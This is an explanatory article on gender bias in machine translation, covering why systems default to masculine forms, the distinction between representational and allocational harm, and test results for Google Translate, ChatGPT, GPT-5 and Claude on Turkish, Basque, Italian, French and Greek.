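# Representational and allocational harms from gender bias in machine translation

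## How machine translation comes to choose a gender

Machine translation software converts a source text in one language into a target text in another. Languages differ in how much they require a speaker to reveal about a person's gender, so the software often has to add a gender that the source leaves open. Sometimes it also changes a gender that the source states. Researchers were describing such errors by 2004. In 2014 the historian of science Londa Schiebinger publicly criticised them after a commercial system translated an interview with her and repeatedly referred to her as "he", although the text mentioned several times that she was a woman. Researchers now divide the resulting harms into representational harm, which concerns how a group is portrayed, and allocational harm, which concerns who gets a resource or an opportunity. Both begin when grammar and probability lead the software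 to use a gendered word that the source does not support.

More than a billion people a month use Google to translate about a trillion words, some of them in the Translate app and some in web search or through a phone camera, according to Yao (2026) in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*. Google Translate used word statistics when it opened in 2006, moved to neural networks in 2016 and now also uses Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose language models. People also translate with chatbots such as ChatGPT, which has more than one billion users across all purposes, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI quietly launches ChatGPT Translate with support for 25 languages* (2026) describes the separate translation page that OpenAI opened in January. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, reports live speech translation in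 over 70 languages on phones and in video calls, and by September Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's latest upgrade makes talking across languages easier*, had found a similar option in the Gemini chatbot. Some people read machine translations without asking for them, because a web search can lead to pages that software has translated automatically, as Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021) note in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*.

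### What a language makes its speakers specify

Savoldi and colleagues sort languages by how they express gender. Turkish and Finnish are genderless languages, which mark gender in little except kinship terms and forms of address. The Turkish sentence "O iyi bir arkadaş" describes someone as a good friend without indicating whether that person is a man or a woman. English is a notional gender language, in which pronouns and a few nouns such as "actress" express gender but most words do not. The English translations, "He is a good friend" and "She is a good friend", differ in one word. Spanish, Italian and Arabic are grammatical gender languages, in which every noun belongs to a class, and articles, adjectives and some verb forms agree with it. The Spanish translations, "Él es un buen amigo" for a man and "Ella es una buena amiga" for a woman, differ in four words out of five.

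Sentences in a grammatically "genderless" language can still indicate a person's gender. Basque has no gendered pronouns, but *izeba* means "aunt" and a first name usually indicates a person's gender.

Problems arise mostly when the target language requires gender information that the source text doesn't contain, as can happen from Turkish into English or from English into Spanish. A source text is ambiguous about a person if nothing in it indicates that person's gender. "She is a boss" is not ambiguous, and its one correct Spanish version is "Ella es una jefa". "The secretary was angry with the boss" is ambiguous about both people, so Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024) count four valid Spanish versions in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*. With *n* such people, there are 2ⁿ versions. An English sentence can also be ambiguous about the speaker's gender. The Italian translation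 of "I have become a student" uses *diventata* if the speaker is a woman and *diventato* if the speaker is a man.

Human translators also have to choose a gender when the target language requires one and the source text doesn't give it. Daphne du Maurier never gives the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, but translators into five languages with grammatical gender each made the cook a man or a woman. A human translator can at least look for evidence elsewhere or ask the author.

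### Why the most probable sentence has a gender

Training adjusts a translation system's internal numbers until the system is good at predicting the words people wrote in a very large amount of text. To translate, the system uses the source text and the translation so far to assign a probability to every possible next word.

The Turkish sentence "O iyi bir arkadaş" can be translated into Spanish without a pronoun, but the article after "Es" must be "un" or "una", because standard Spanish has no gender-neutral alternative. Suppose a system gives "un" a probability of 0.6 and "una" 0.4 (the figures are invented). Agreement then makes "buen amigo" almost certain after "un" and "buena amiga" almost certain after "una". The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so "Es un buen amigo" ends up near 0.6 and "Es una buena amiga"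 near 0.4. A system that outputs its most probable sentence will therefore choose the masculine one every time, turning a 60 to 40 split in the probabilities into 100 to 0 in the translations. Because it outputs only one sentence, the user doesn't see that the feminine translation was also probable.

English grammar forces the choice less strictly, since "They are a good friend" leaves the gender open. If a system produces "he" anyway, it is probably because "he" was much more common in similar training sentences.

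In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020), Roberts, Liang and colleagues tried to measure what the search for the most probable sentence contributes. They compared beam search, which keeps a handful of the best-scoring partial sentences at each step and returns the best complete one, with sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability. From German into English, sampling recovered 35% of the instances of "she" in the human translations, and beam search 4%. However, to make the two systems equal in overall quality, the researchers trained the one with beam search on only a third of a pass through the data, so thin training may account for part of the gap.

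Their tests on fully trained systems are more convincing. When translating into English, where masculine pronouns were more common in the training data, search raised the masculine share. Into German, it raised the share of *sie*, which is more common than *er* ("he") because it means "they" and "you" as well as "she". Search favours frequent forms, and the more frequent gendered form is usually the masculine. *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024) finds a similar tendency in sentence structure, even where the system's probabilities resemble the habits of human translators. The effect was largest for patterns that appeared a little under half the time with sampling. If gendered forms behave the same way, which the study did not test, search distorts them most where the system's probabilities are fairly even.

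Chatbots usually add some randomness, so the same sentence may be translated with *amigo* one day and *amiga* the next. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) mention this as a limitation of their tests, for which they turned the randomness off in several models. Even with randomness, each translation still uses one gender, and one gender is still more likely than the other.

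Gender bias in translation comes largely from the training text. Women spoke only 30% of the sentences in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament debates that researchers use to train translation systems. Writers also tend to mention a doctor's gender when she is a woman and leave it out when he is a man, so the plain word "doctor" becomes associated with men. Savoldi and colleagues cite a search of English texts that found 155 phrases like "woman doctor" or "lady doctor" and 14 with "male doctor".

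Associations between particular words can push a translation towards either gender. Garg and colleagues explain that English "the nurse" often becomes Spanish *enfermera*, a female nurse, because that form is more common in the training data. Putting "pretty" before "baker" makes systems more likely to choose the feminine form. Ghosh and Chatterjee (2024), in *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages*, describe tests of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on Bengali, whose third-person pronouns are all gender-neutral. GPT-3 used "he" for doctors and "she" for receptionists. When the person in the sentence was also cooking or cleaning the house, it used "she" for doctors too.

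*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) tested whether systems that translate speech from English simply reproduce, word by word, the gender proportions in their training data. It used systems whose entire training data could be inspected. In that data, about 70% of the occurrences of words that refer to the speaker were masculine. Yet in 140 of the 152 cases where the main system output a feminine form in Italian, that form was the rarer one in the training data. Word-by-word copying is unlikely to produce this result, and the speaker's voice evidently shifted the probabilities. With the audio blanked out, the systems strongly favored masculine forms across the board. The systems were small and learned from recorded talks, and most of the words were not job titles, so the finding does not rule out stereotypes about nurses and engineers, but it suggests that a general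 masculine lean exists alongside them.

Engineering decisions also affect which gender a system chooses. Multilingual systems that share one set of components among all their languages retain less information about gender from the source text than systems with separate components for each language, according to work that Savoldi and colleagues review. For years, Google Translate also gave only one translation for a one-word query, so Italian users who entered "professor" saw only the masculine *professore*. In 2018, it began to show both the feminine and masculine forms.

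### Silent sources, overridden genders and lost neutral forms

What counts as a correct translation depends on what the source contained, and here it helps to keep three situations apart.

Sometimes the source text doesn't indicate a person's gender, so the system chooses one. The Hungarian "ő egy mérnök" means that someone is an engineer, but the English comes out as "he is an engineer". A reader can't tell from the text alone whether this is wrong, because the engineer may be a man. But if a woman enters "I have become a student" and gets the Italian masculine *diventato*, the translation of her own words is wrong, even though nothing she typed indicated her gender. In speech translation, her voice might have led the system to choose the feminine form, but voice is an uncertain guide to how a person identifies, so a system that relies on it will misgender some speakers.

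The source may also specify a gender that the system overrides. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, built a widely used test from sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". "Her" cannot refer to the nurse, since English would then need "herself", so the doctor is a woman, and a system that translates "doctor" into Spanish as *médico* instead of *médica* contradicts the source. Newer systems still make this error. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, report two Italian translations that ChatGPT produced in September 2025. A housekeeper referred to as "he" in the English became the feminine *la governante*, and a farmer referred to as "she" became the masculine *il contadino*.

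The associations of "housekeeper" can override a plain pronoun in this way because both influence the model's choice of the next word. Manna and colleagues also examined attention in three open models, meaning the weights that govern how much each earlier word influences the next one. In sentence pairs where a model had handled both "he" and "she" correctly, "she" received more attention than "he". They interpret this as a sign that the model needs extra evidence to depart from a masculine default. They acknowledge that attention weights show correlation, not causation, but their interpretation fits the masculine preference that Conti and colleagues found by a different method.

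A system can also lose a neutral form that the source uses. English "they" can refer to one person, and many non-binary people, whose gender is not simply male or female, use it as their pronoun. In the tests that Ghosh and Chatterjee describe, GPT-3 translated 50 sentences of the type "They are a doctor" into Bengali and rendered "they" as a plural, even though Bengali has neutral singular pronouns. Spanish is harder because its standard forms are masculine or feminine. Speakers who want something else use new endings, as in "Elle es une buene amigue" ("They are a good friend"). A system that translates this English sentence as "Es un buen amigo" replaces the neutral form with a masculine one.

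Because "they" is ambiguous, it can be hard to tell whether a gendered translation has lost a neutral form or filled in a gender that the source left unstated. Manna and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" with "they" in their test sentences and treated the result as containing no gender cue. Between 75% and 86% of the gendered job titles that the models produced were masculine. If "they" means that the writer does not know the person's gender, those titles are guesses, and some would turn out right. But if "they" refers to a non-binary person, all the gendered titles, including the feminine ones, misgender that person.

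### When errors amount to bias

Savoldi and colleagues take their definition of bias from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 defined a biased computer system as one that systematically and unfairly disadvantages some people or groups compared with others. A translation system is therefore gender-biased if it systematically and unfairly treats people or references of one gender worse than those of another.

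Gender bias in machine translation is a systematic pattern of gender errors. A single error, such as translating a male housekeeper as *governante*, does not establish a pattern. A system whose gender errors fell at random on men and women in every occupation would be inaccurate but not biased. *ConGA* (2026), which sets out a method for annotating gender in translations from English into Italian, makes the same distinction and finds that the errors of the language models it evaluates show a systemic imbalance, not random variation. A consistent pattern is not biased if the translations are correct, as when a system always translates Basque *izeba* ("aunt") with a feminine noun.

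When the source text doesn't specify gender, bias can only be detected by comparing many translations with a baseline. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, used Google Translate to translate Hungarian sentences about occupations into English. They compared the pronouns with those expected from a hypothetical unbiased translator, based on the actual shares of men and women in each occupation in the countries of both languages, and on a survey of which jobs Hungarians perceive as masculine or feminine. They found bias against both genders, but much more often against women. Murillo and colleagues compared translations from Basque into Spanish and French with local employment figures. Every system they tested, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, favoured masculine forms, and the excess was largest for housekeepers, 96.5% of whom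 are women in the Basque Country.

The choice of comparison involves a view of what is fair. If nine in ten engineers are men, a system that calls nine in ten of them "he" matches employment figures but not an even split. Some people would object to using the employment figures, since they partly reflect past discrimination. For any one sentence, a system that always returns its most probable translation cannot match either standard, because everyone who enters "ő egy mérnök" gets the same pronoun.

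## What representational and allocational harm mean

The distinction between representational and allocational harm comes from research on automated systems in general. In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented *The Problem With Bias: Allocative Versus Representational Harms in Machine Learning* at SIGCIS, a conference on the history of computing. Crawford brought the distinction to a much larger audience the same year with her keynote "The Trouble with Bias" at the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS.

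### The definitions of 2017

An allocational harm (Crawford said "allocative") occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource" (talk quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*). Crawford gave the hypothetical example of a bank whose software keeps denying mortgages to women. She also described real software that rated Black defendants as a higher risk than white defendants, so more Black defendants were detained before trial.

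In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) say that allocational harms arise when an automated system allocates resources, such as credit, or opportunities, such as jobs, unfairly to different social groups. The word "unfairly" is needed because the previous definition, taken literally, covers every loan a bank refuses.

Representational harms, in Crawford's words, occur when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity". Her examples included Google Photos, which had labelled Black people as "gorillas", a comparison that racists have used for centuries to deny that Black people are human. According to Blodgett and colleagues, a system can cause representational harm by representing some groups less favourably than others, demeaning them, or failing to recognise that they exist. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational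 Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) emphasise how a system's outputs affect what people believe about a group and, through those beliefs, the group's standing in society.

Crawford described allocational harm as immediate, easy to quantify, discrete and transactional, and representational harm as long-term, difficult to formalise, diffuse and cultural. In the mortgage example, the bank turns down a particular woman on a particular day, and an auditor can compare how often it refuses women and men with similar incomes. When pictures of male executives lower a girl's expectations, nobody can trace the harm to a particular day or a single source.

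These contrasts describe typical cases and aren't part of the definitions. A refused mortgage can affect a family for decades, and Google Photos put its label on particular photographs. Researchers can also count some representational patterns quite easily, as Farkas and Németh did with the pronouns in translations from Hungarian, but measuring how those pronouns affect readers' beliefs is much harder.

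Notes on the talk from the technology publisher Packt list five types of representational harm: stereotyping; failures of recognition, as when a camera cannot detect a dark-skinned face; denigration, or the use of offensive labels; under-representation, as when an image search for "CEO" returned a single woman at the bottom of the page; and ex-nomination, a term from cultural criticism for treating a dominant group as the norm that needs no name. (The heading in the notes calls all five "allocative", evidently a slip.)

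One of Crawford's examples of stereotyping was Google Translate's handling of Turkish. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, describes what happens when sentences are translated from English to Turkish and back. "She is a doctor" and "He is a nurse" correctly become the genderless "O bir doktor" and "O bir hemşire", but translation engines often turn these back into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse".

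Nobody loses a job or a loan because of that round trip, which is why machine translation entered this literature mainly as a case of representational harm. Katzman and colleagues observe that language software does not typically allocate resources and is therefore less prone to allocational harm. A translation system can still contribute to such harm if someone relies on its output to decide who gets something. Kong imagines two job applicants in Germany, one with a résumé translated accurately from English and the other with a résumé translated from Igbo, a Nigerian language that translation software has served poorly. The first may get access to jobs that the second does not. Kong's example concerns language, not gender, but a gender error would likewise cause allocational harm only if someone, such as an employer or an official, read the translation and acted on it.

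### Search adverts and the link between the two harms

Crawford said that representational harm can take place "regardless of whether resources are being withheld". She also argued that it can lead to allocational harm, citing as evidence a 2013 study of search adverts by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney.

Sweeney searched Google and the Reuters news site for 2,184 full names of real people, whose first names were common among either Black or white Americans. Many of the searches brought up adverts from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. On the Reuters site, 60% of the company's adverts for Black-identifying names used the word "arrest", compared with 48% for white-identifying names. The wording did not depend on whether the company had an arrest record for the name. A search for Latanya Farrell produced an advert implying that she might have been arrested, although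 the company had no arrest record for her. Searches for three people called Jill produced neutral adverts, although the company had arrest records under all three full names.

An advert like this associates Black people with crime, which is a representational harm. If an employer looks up an applicant, sees the advert and hires someone else, the applicant also suffers an allocational harm. Sweeney measured the adverts, not employers' decisions, so the study documents the first harm and makes the second plausible. Gizmodo quotes Crawford as saying the stereotype would be a problem outside hiring.

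The claim that a demeaning portrayal is harmful in itself is a moral one, while the claim that it causes people to lose jobs or money is causal and has to be tested. A failure to find lost jobs would count against the causal claim but not the moral one.

### Unfair shares and unequal standing

Kong, a philosopher, argues that the two harms are wrong for different reasons. Allocational harm violates distributive equality, the idea that benefits and burdens should be equally distributed. Philosophers disagree about what should be equal, but most research on fairness in machine learning favours opportunity. On any of these views, the bank is clearly wrong, because women get less credit than men based on a characteristic that has no bearing on whether they should have it.

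The Turkish round trip doesn't fit this account, because nobody has received a smaller share of anything. For cases like this, Kong turns to relational equality, the idea that people should relate to one another without superiors and inferiors, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson set out in a 1999 essay. Anderson distinguishes hierarchies of esteem (which groups people honour or stigmatise), standing (whose interests institutions take into account) and domination (who is subject to someone else's unaccountable power). Software that repeatedly translates female doctors as men reinforces a hierarchy of esteem, because it helps present a prestigious job as a man's. By the same reasoning, software that has no way to refer to a non-binary person reinforces a hierarchy of standing, because it serves only people who fit one of two gender categories.

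Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, suggest that stereotypes can be harmful even when they are roughly accurate. Their example is an older case in which image searches for "doctor" returned mostly men and searches for "nurse" mostly women. The results more or less matched the American workforce, but Engelmann and Susser think they were arguably harmful because they reinforced associations that give women lower social and economic status. Their test comes from the political theorist Nancy Fraser, who asks whether social arrangements let all adults interact as peers. That requires enough material resources and the absence of institutionalised norms that systematically devalue some kinds of people. Whether a picture passes this test therefore doesn't depend on its accuracy alone.

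If they are right, a translation system that matched employment figures perfectly, and so was unbiased by one common standard, could still do representational harm. They accept that there are reasonable arguments on the other side, and that departing from reality may make a system less reliable and less trusted. Unlike image search, translation is also constrained by a source text. "She is a doctor" should be translated as a sentence about a woman, whatever share of doctors are women, and few people would want software to turn a male doctor into a woman to raise women's social standing. The argument about accurate stereotypes therefore applies only where the source leaves gender open.

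Some critics doubt that a second, relational kind of equality is needed, since respect could be treated as another good to distribute and stereotypes as a burden to spread evenly across groups. Kong replies that esteem and standing exist between people and so cannot be divided, and that the reason to want equal shares of respect would be that people are equals, which is itself the relational principle. This reply seems right about respect but is less obvious for pronouns, which software can divide equally between men and women. Kong, however, denies that equal counts amount to equal relations.

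The opposite objection is that relational equality could explain both kinds of harm, since a person whom banks turn away because of her sex is hardly living as an equal. Kong replies that when theorists treat one injustice as a by-product of another, people tend to neglect it, as Marxists did when they attributed sexism and racism to class exploitation. This warns of a practical risk but doesn't show that the reduction is false. Engelmann and Susser report a better argument, also from Fraser. A company may move its production abroad for profit and lay off its workers even though no one thought less of them or their work. If the layoffs are unjust, the injustice isn't in how anyone regarded the workers. The same example counts against a stronger claim in Packt's notes on the keynote, that representational harm is at the root of all allocational harm.

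Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) argue in *Can Relational Egalitarians Supply Both an Account of Justice* that defenders of relational equality cannot easily use it to explain both what justice is and why democracy is valuable, because an understanding of "social relations" that suits one task makes the theory less plausible for the other. Their paper is not about software, but what counts as a social relation also matters for translation, because the woman in a translated news story and the foreign reader who takes her for a man may never interact. Kong would presumably answer that the relevant relation holds between groups and that many small portrayals sustain it.

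Both accounts also assume that equality matters morally, but people disagree about how much. A woman who rejects egalitarianism altogether can still object to a translation that refers to her as a man, because it is a false statement about her.

The two harms can occur together. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (2022) points out that a machine-learning model can distribute benefits unfairly and, separately, portray people disrespectfully. Kong gives the example of a lawsuit in which LGBTQ video makers accused YouTube of flagging harmless videos as adult content because of words such as "gay" and "transgender". The creators lost advertising income, which is an allocational harm. The flags also treated ordinary queer life as indecent, a representational harm that repaying the income would not undo.

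### Error, bias, harm and offence

Researchers often conflate these four. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) help separate them in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, borrowing a distinction from the philosophy of language between what a speaker does in saying something and the effects of saying it. They treat a language system's output as the act and representational harm as its effect on the world.

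Not every translation error harms someone. For example, a system might translate "My aunt is a nurse" as "Mi tía es enfermero", with the masculine noun. If the user corrects the word before sending the message, the user loses a few seconds and the error probably has no other effect.

A translation system can show a biased pattern of errors before those errors reach any user. If it always translates "My uncle is a lawyer" correctly but regularly uses the masculine *abogado* for "My aunt is a lawyer," a researcher can establish the bias from test sentences that no member of the public will read.

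Harm is an effect on people, and a translation can cause it without containing an error. Suppose a system always translates the Hungarian "ő egy mérnök" as "he is an engineer", and every engineer in question happens to be a man. Each translation is true, but a girl who reads hundreds of them may still come to believe that engineers are men.

A translation can offend readers even when the software is unbiased. "Women can't drive" is accurately translated into Spanish as "Las mujeres no saben conducir", which will offend some readers. The contempt is in the original, so a system that toned it down would be translating badly. A translation can also harm a woman without offending her, since she may never find out that it attributed her work to "him".

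Engelmann and Susser explain that, under Fraser's test, hurt feelings alone are not enough to establish an injustice. White supremacists may say that living alongside other races damages their self-esteem, but their claim is invalid because giving them what they want would subordinate other people. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) use a broader definition that includes harms to people's thoughts and feelings, so they may count as harm some of what looks like mere offence.

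### What researchers said they were studying, and what they measured

In a 2020 survey, Blodgett and colleagues used the 2017 distinction to sort research on bias in language technology. They found 146 papers on written text, eight of which dealt with machine translation. They recorded the harm named as each paper's motivation separately from the harm its technique could measure or reduce. A paper could fall into several categories, so each set of counts adds up to more than 146.

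| Category | Papers with this motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations between a system's behaviour and language associated with a group | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

Thirty papers cited unfair allocation as a reason for the research, and four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. In 16% of the papers, the authors named an immediate representational harm, such as stereotyping, alongside a more distant allocational one. Usually they imagined that the stereotypes would affect software that filters résumés. Many justified their choice of topic by this possible effect without measuring whether it occurred. Blodgett and colleagues object that this makes representational harm seem important only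 as a cause of allocational harm, and recommend treating it as harmful in its own right.

About a third of the papers had no apparent moral motivation and often dealt only with system performance. One of the survey's examples is a 2020 paper by Saunders and Byrne, who noted that translations are better for sentences that involve men or stereotypical gender roles. In the passage that Blodgett and colleagues quote, Saunders and Byrne describe this as a matter of identifiable errors and don't say whom the errors harm or how.

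These numbers are dated, since the survey covered papers available before May 2020. Later reviews found that the vagueness persisted. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reviews 189 papers from ten years of publications at four leading venues and finds that researchers often study bias without clearly defining it and consider only gender. Its ten years include the period before 2020, so it cannot show by itself whether practice has improved since. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025), a survey of newer work on bias between cultures, criticizes most earlier papers for describing the harms only vaguely. Both findings concern definitions, so neither shows whether the gap between 30 and 4 has closed.

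Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested common bias measures on ten language models and two tasks in which a model's predictions feed into decisions about who gets something. Measures based on average performance gaps, or on the distance between two groups' distributions, did not reliably reveal unequal outcomes. Outcomes also depend on how predictions are used to make decisions, especially when there isn't enough for everyone.

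A measure of bias can miss an unequal outcome, as an example with invented scores shows. Three women and three men apply for one job, and software scores them out of 10. The women each get 6, and the men get 3, 6 and 9. Both groups average 6, so comparing averages shows no bias, but a man gets the job. If men's scores are always more spread out than women's, men will get such jobs again and again. A count of masculine pronouns in translated references is even less direct evidence of who gets the job, because it doesn't include the scores an employer would give the applicants after reading those references.

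## Representational harm in translated text

The number of masculine pronouns in a translation bears directly on how it portrays people, though it is weak evidence about who gets a job. Savoldi and colleagues divide representational harm in translation into under-representation, which makes a group less visible, and stereotyping, which spreads negative generalisations about it. Under-representation can affect both how a text refers to members of a group and how they sound when software translates their own words.

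### Missing women, missing forms and lesser jobs

Two of the models that Manna and colleagues tested never used *la meccanica*, the Italian for a female mechanic. Such a model translates "The mechanic said she had finished" as "Il meccanico ha detto di aver finito", and nothing in the Italian shows that the mechanic is a woman. If this happens to most of the women in a text, the translation has fewer women than the source. Ghosh and Chatterjee imagine a Bengali novel in which a female doctor becomes a man in English, leaving the novelist to convince English readers that the doctor is a woman.

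Machine translation can remove references to non-binary people by replacing their pronouns with gendered ones. "They are a doctor" can be translated into French as "Iel est médecin", using a newer pronoun that combines *il* ("he") and *elle* ("she"). A system may instead produce "Ils sont médecins", which describes several doctors and makes them grammatically masculine. *FairTranslate* (2025), which presents a set of English sentences for testing translation into French, describes how systems mistake singular "they" for a plural and then add a gender.

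Translation software can also change how people refer to themselves. A woman who types "I'm exhausted but happy" may get the Spanish "Estoy agotado pero contento", whose masculine adjectives present her as a man. A non-binary user who would write *agotade* is unlikely to get that form. Savoldi and colleagues also consider changes to a person's style of speech. Some research has found that women use more hedges, such as "it seems that", so a translation that drops them may make a woman sound less like herself. Savoldi and colleagues warn that such differences are far from universal. They also suggest that if translations favour the dominant group's way of speaking, users may take it for the most correct or prestigious one.

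One example of stereotyping is a system that uses the feminine for a teacher and the masculine for a lecturer, which puts women in the less prestigious job. *Automatically Identifying Gender Issues in Machine Translation using Perturbations* (2020) gives a similar example from real translations. The English sentence was a question about asking "the manager" what a job would pay, and the French translation used the masculine *au gestionnaire*. When the researchers changed only "manager" to "secretary", the translation used the feminine *à la secrétaire*.

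*Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google Translate handled an English sentence in which six people enter a bar. In the Greek translation, the doctor, the CEO and the plumber became men, and the nurse, the secretary and the cleaner became women. The plumber's translation as a man suggests that the system follows common beliefs about who does which job, whether or not the job has much status.

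Even a correct feminine form can imply lower status. In French, a *couturier* is a fashion designer, but a *couturière* is a seamstress, so a system that correctly identifies a designer as a woman may still translate her job title as "seamstress".

A translation that renders a female surgeon as a man can both under-represent women and slightly reinforce the stereotype that surgery is a man's job. To distinguish these harms, researchers need many sentences in which they control both the job and the gender.

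### A stereotype test with numbers

WinoMT, a test by Stanovsky and colleagues, checks whether translations preserve gender, using 3,888 English sentences in which a pronoun settles the gender of a person with a given job. A program finds the job title in the translation, works out its grammatical gender and compares it with the pronoun. Stereotyping can be measured by comparing results on two subsets of 1,584 sentences each, one where the pronoun fits the stereotype, as with a librarian called "she", and one where it goes against it, as with a librarian called "he".

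Manna and colleagues ran the test from English into Italian on TowerInstruct, a small open model tuned for translation. It gave the right gender in 75.9% of the stereotypical sentences and 49.7% of the counter-stereotypical ones. The difference, 26.2 percentage points, is the stereotype gap. A model that relied only on the pronoun would have a gap of zero, because the pronoun is equally clear in both subsets.

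The same results, sorted by pronoun and type of job, reveal a second tendency.

| Pronoun in the English sentence | Correct, jobs stereotyped as men's | Correct, jobs stereotyped as women's |
|---|---|---|
| "he" | 86.5% | 58.4% |
| "she" | 40.9% | 65.4% |

The model was right about 72% of the time for "he" and 53% for "she", a 19-point gap that stereotypes alone would not explain, since their effects on men and women would balance out on average. It did worst on women in jobs stereotyped as men's, where both the stereotype and the general masculine bias favour a masculine translation. The test marked 59% of these translations wrong, but not all of them were masculine, because it also counts a translation as wrong if the program cannot detect any gender in it.

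Accuracy can overstate how well a model uses pronouns. A model that always translates "librarian" as the feminine *bibliotecaria* gets every female librarian right without using the pronoun. Manna and colleagues therefore also used pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" and "she", and counted a pair as correct only when the model got both sentences right. TowerInstruct did so for 36.7% of pairs.

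An earlier version of the same model, before its developers trained it to follow translation instructions, scored 12.3%. That training also raised accuracy for women from 22.6% to 52.0% on the full test, while accuracy for men fell from 78.4% to 72.9%. Manna and colleagues describe this as a redistribution, but moving errors from women to men would not by itself triple the number of pairs in which both are right, so the model must also have learned to use the pronoun more.

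A large stereotype gap is avoidable. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) measured the gap in speech translation with a spoken version of WinoMT. The most even-handed systems transcribed the speech and then translated the text with Tower+, a newer relative of TowerInstruct. Their stereotype gaps were close to zero, as were the differences in how well they translated references to men and women. This is good evidence that a system can learn to use a pronoun to choose the right gender, but it doesn't show what the same system does when no pronoun indicates the gender.

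### Current systems when the source is silent

*ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns* (2023), which Ghosh and Chatterjee draw on in their account of Bengali, reports tests in which ChatGPT translated sentences about 50 jobs on each of ten days. ChatGPT used only "he" for 29 of the jobs, including engineer and plumber, and only "she" for 11, including nurse and hairdresser. It wrote "he/she" every time for six others, including lawyer, and never used "they" for any job.

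Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues have since tested a much wider range of jobs, using 9,805 short English texts, such as news reports and conversations, that cover all 436 occupations in an international classification. A language model wrote the texts, and specialists in gender studies and related fields removed any that revealed a person's gender. Six systems translated the texts into French and Greek. When Google Translate used a gendered form, it was masculine about 96% of the time in French and 98% in Greek. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were about 93% and 96%.

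They also grouped jobs by how masculine or feminine people in a 1970s American study rated them. The shares below are converted from their published scores and exclude translations that did not specify a gender.

| System and target language | Masculine forms, "masculine" jobs | Masculine forms, "neutral" jobs | Masculine forms, "feminine" jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, French | 98% | 97.5% | 54.5% |
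| Google Translate, Greek | 99.5% | 99.5% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, French | 97.5% | 93% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Greek | 98.5% | 97.5% | 48% |

The systems treated jobs that people see as neutral almost the same as jobs they see as men's. They translated "visual artist" and "high-school teacher" as masculine about as reliably as "miner". Stereotypes mostly showed up as exceptions to this masculine default, in nursing, midwifery and a few other occupations. Changing the story around a job had little effect on the gender used. On average, the systems used one gender more than 80% of the time for 374 of the 436 occupations, and all of the time for 293 of them.

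Newer models such as GPT-5 still default to the masculine. In the Basque tests by Murillo and colleagues, systems made housekeepers masculine in Spanish about 24 times as often as employment figures would predict. Nurses were the only occupation that several models consistently made mostly feminine, and they did so only slightly more often than the real share of women would predict.

The models differed in how closely their choice of gender matched the real pattern of employment. A model can follow this pattern and still favour men overall, if it uses masculine forms less often for the jobs that more women do. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, GPT-5 scored 0.49 for Spanish, the highest of the 15 systems, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.19. Both models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

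Two smaller studies found similar results. Oprea (2025), in *GENDER RESOLUTION IN GOOGLE TRANSLATE AND CHATGPT*, compared the two systems on 175 constructed sentences and five target languages. ChatGPT more often offered an alternative with the other gender, but its main translation, like Google's, tended to be masculine. *ConGA* reports that both models it evaluates used masculine forms far more often than feminine ones in Italian for people whose gender was ambiguous. It concludes that the models "actively apply a masculine-centric heuristic", but counts of their output cannot establish this.

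### Equal shares, employment figures or perceptions

A bias score for ambiguous sentences depends on whether researchers compare the translations with an equal gender split, employment figures or people's perceptions. In April 2020, Farkas and Németh tested Google Translate on Hungarian sentences about 742 occupations. They argue that an equal split is the wrong standard because most jobs are not evenly split, and they define bias as an exaggeration of the existing split.

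They also allow for the fact that Google Translate gave one pronoun for each sentence. Suppose women hold 60% of the posts in some occupation. A system that always uses "she" misdescribes 40 workers in every 100, and it could not do better with a single pronoun. A system that always uses "he" misdescribes 60. The bias score is the extra error divided by the unavoidable error:

$$B = \frac{E_t - E_o}{E_o} = \frac{60 - 40}{40} = 0.5$$

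Here $E_t$ is the system's error and $E_o$ is the smallest possible error. For example, 73% of Hungarian statisticians are women, but Google Translate used "he", so the score is (73 − 27)/27, or 1.7.

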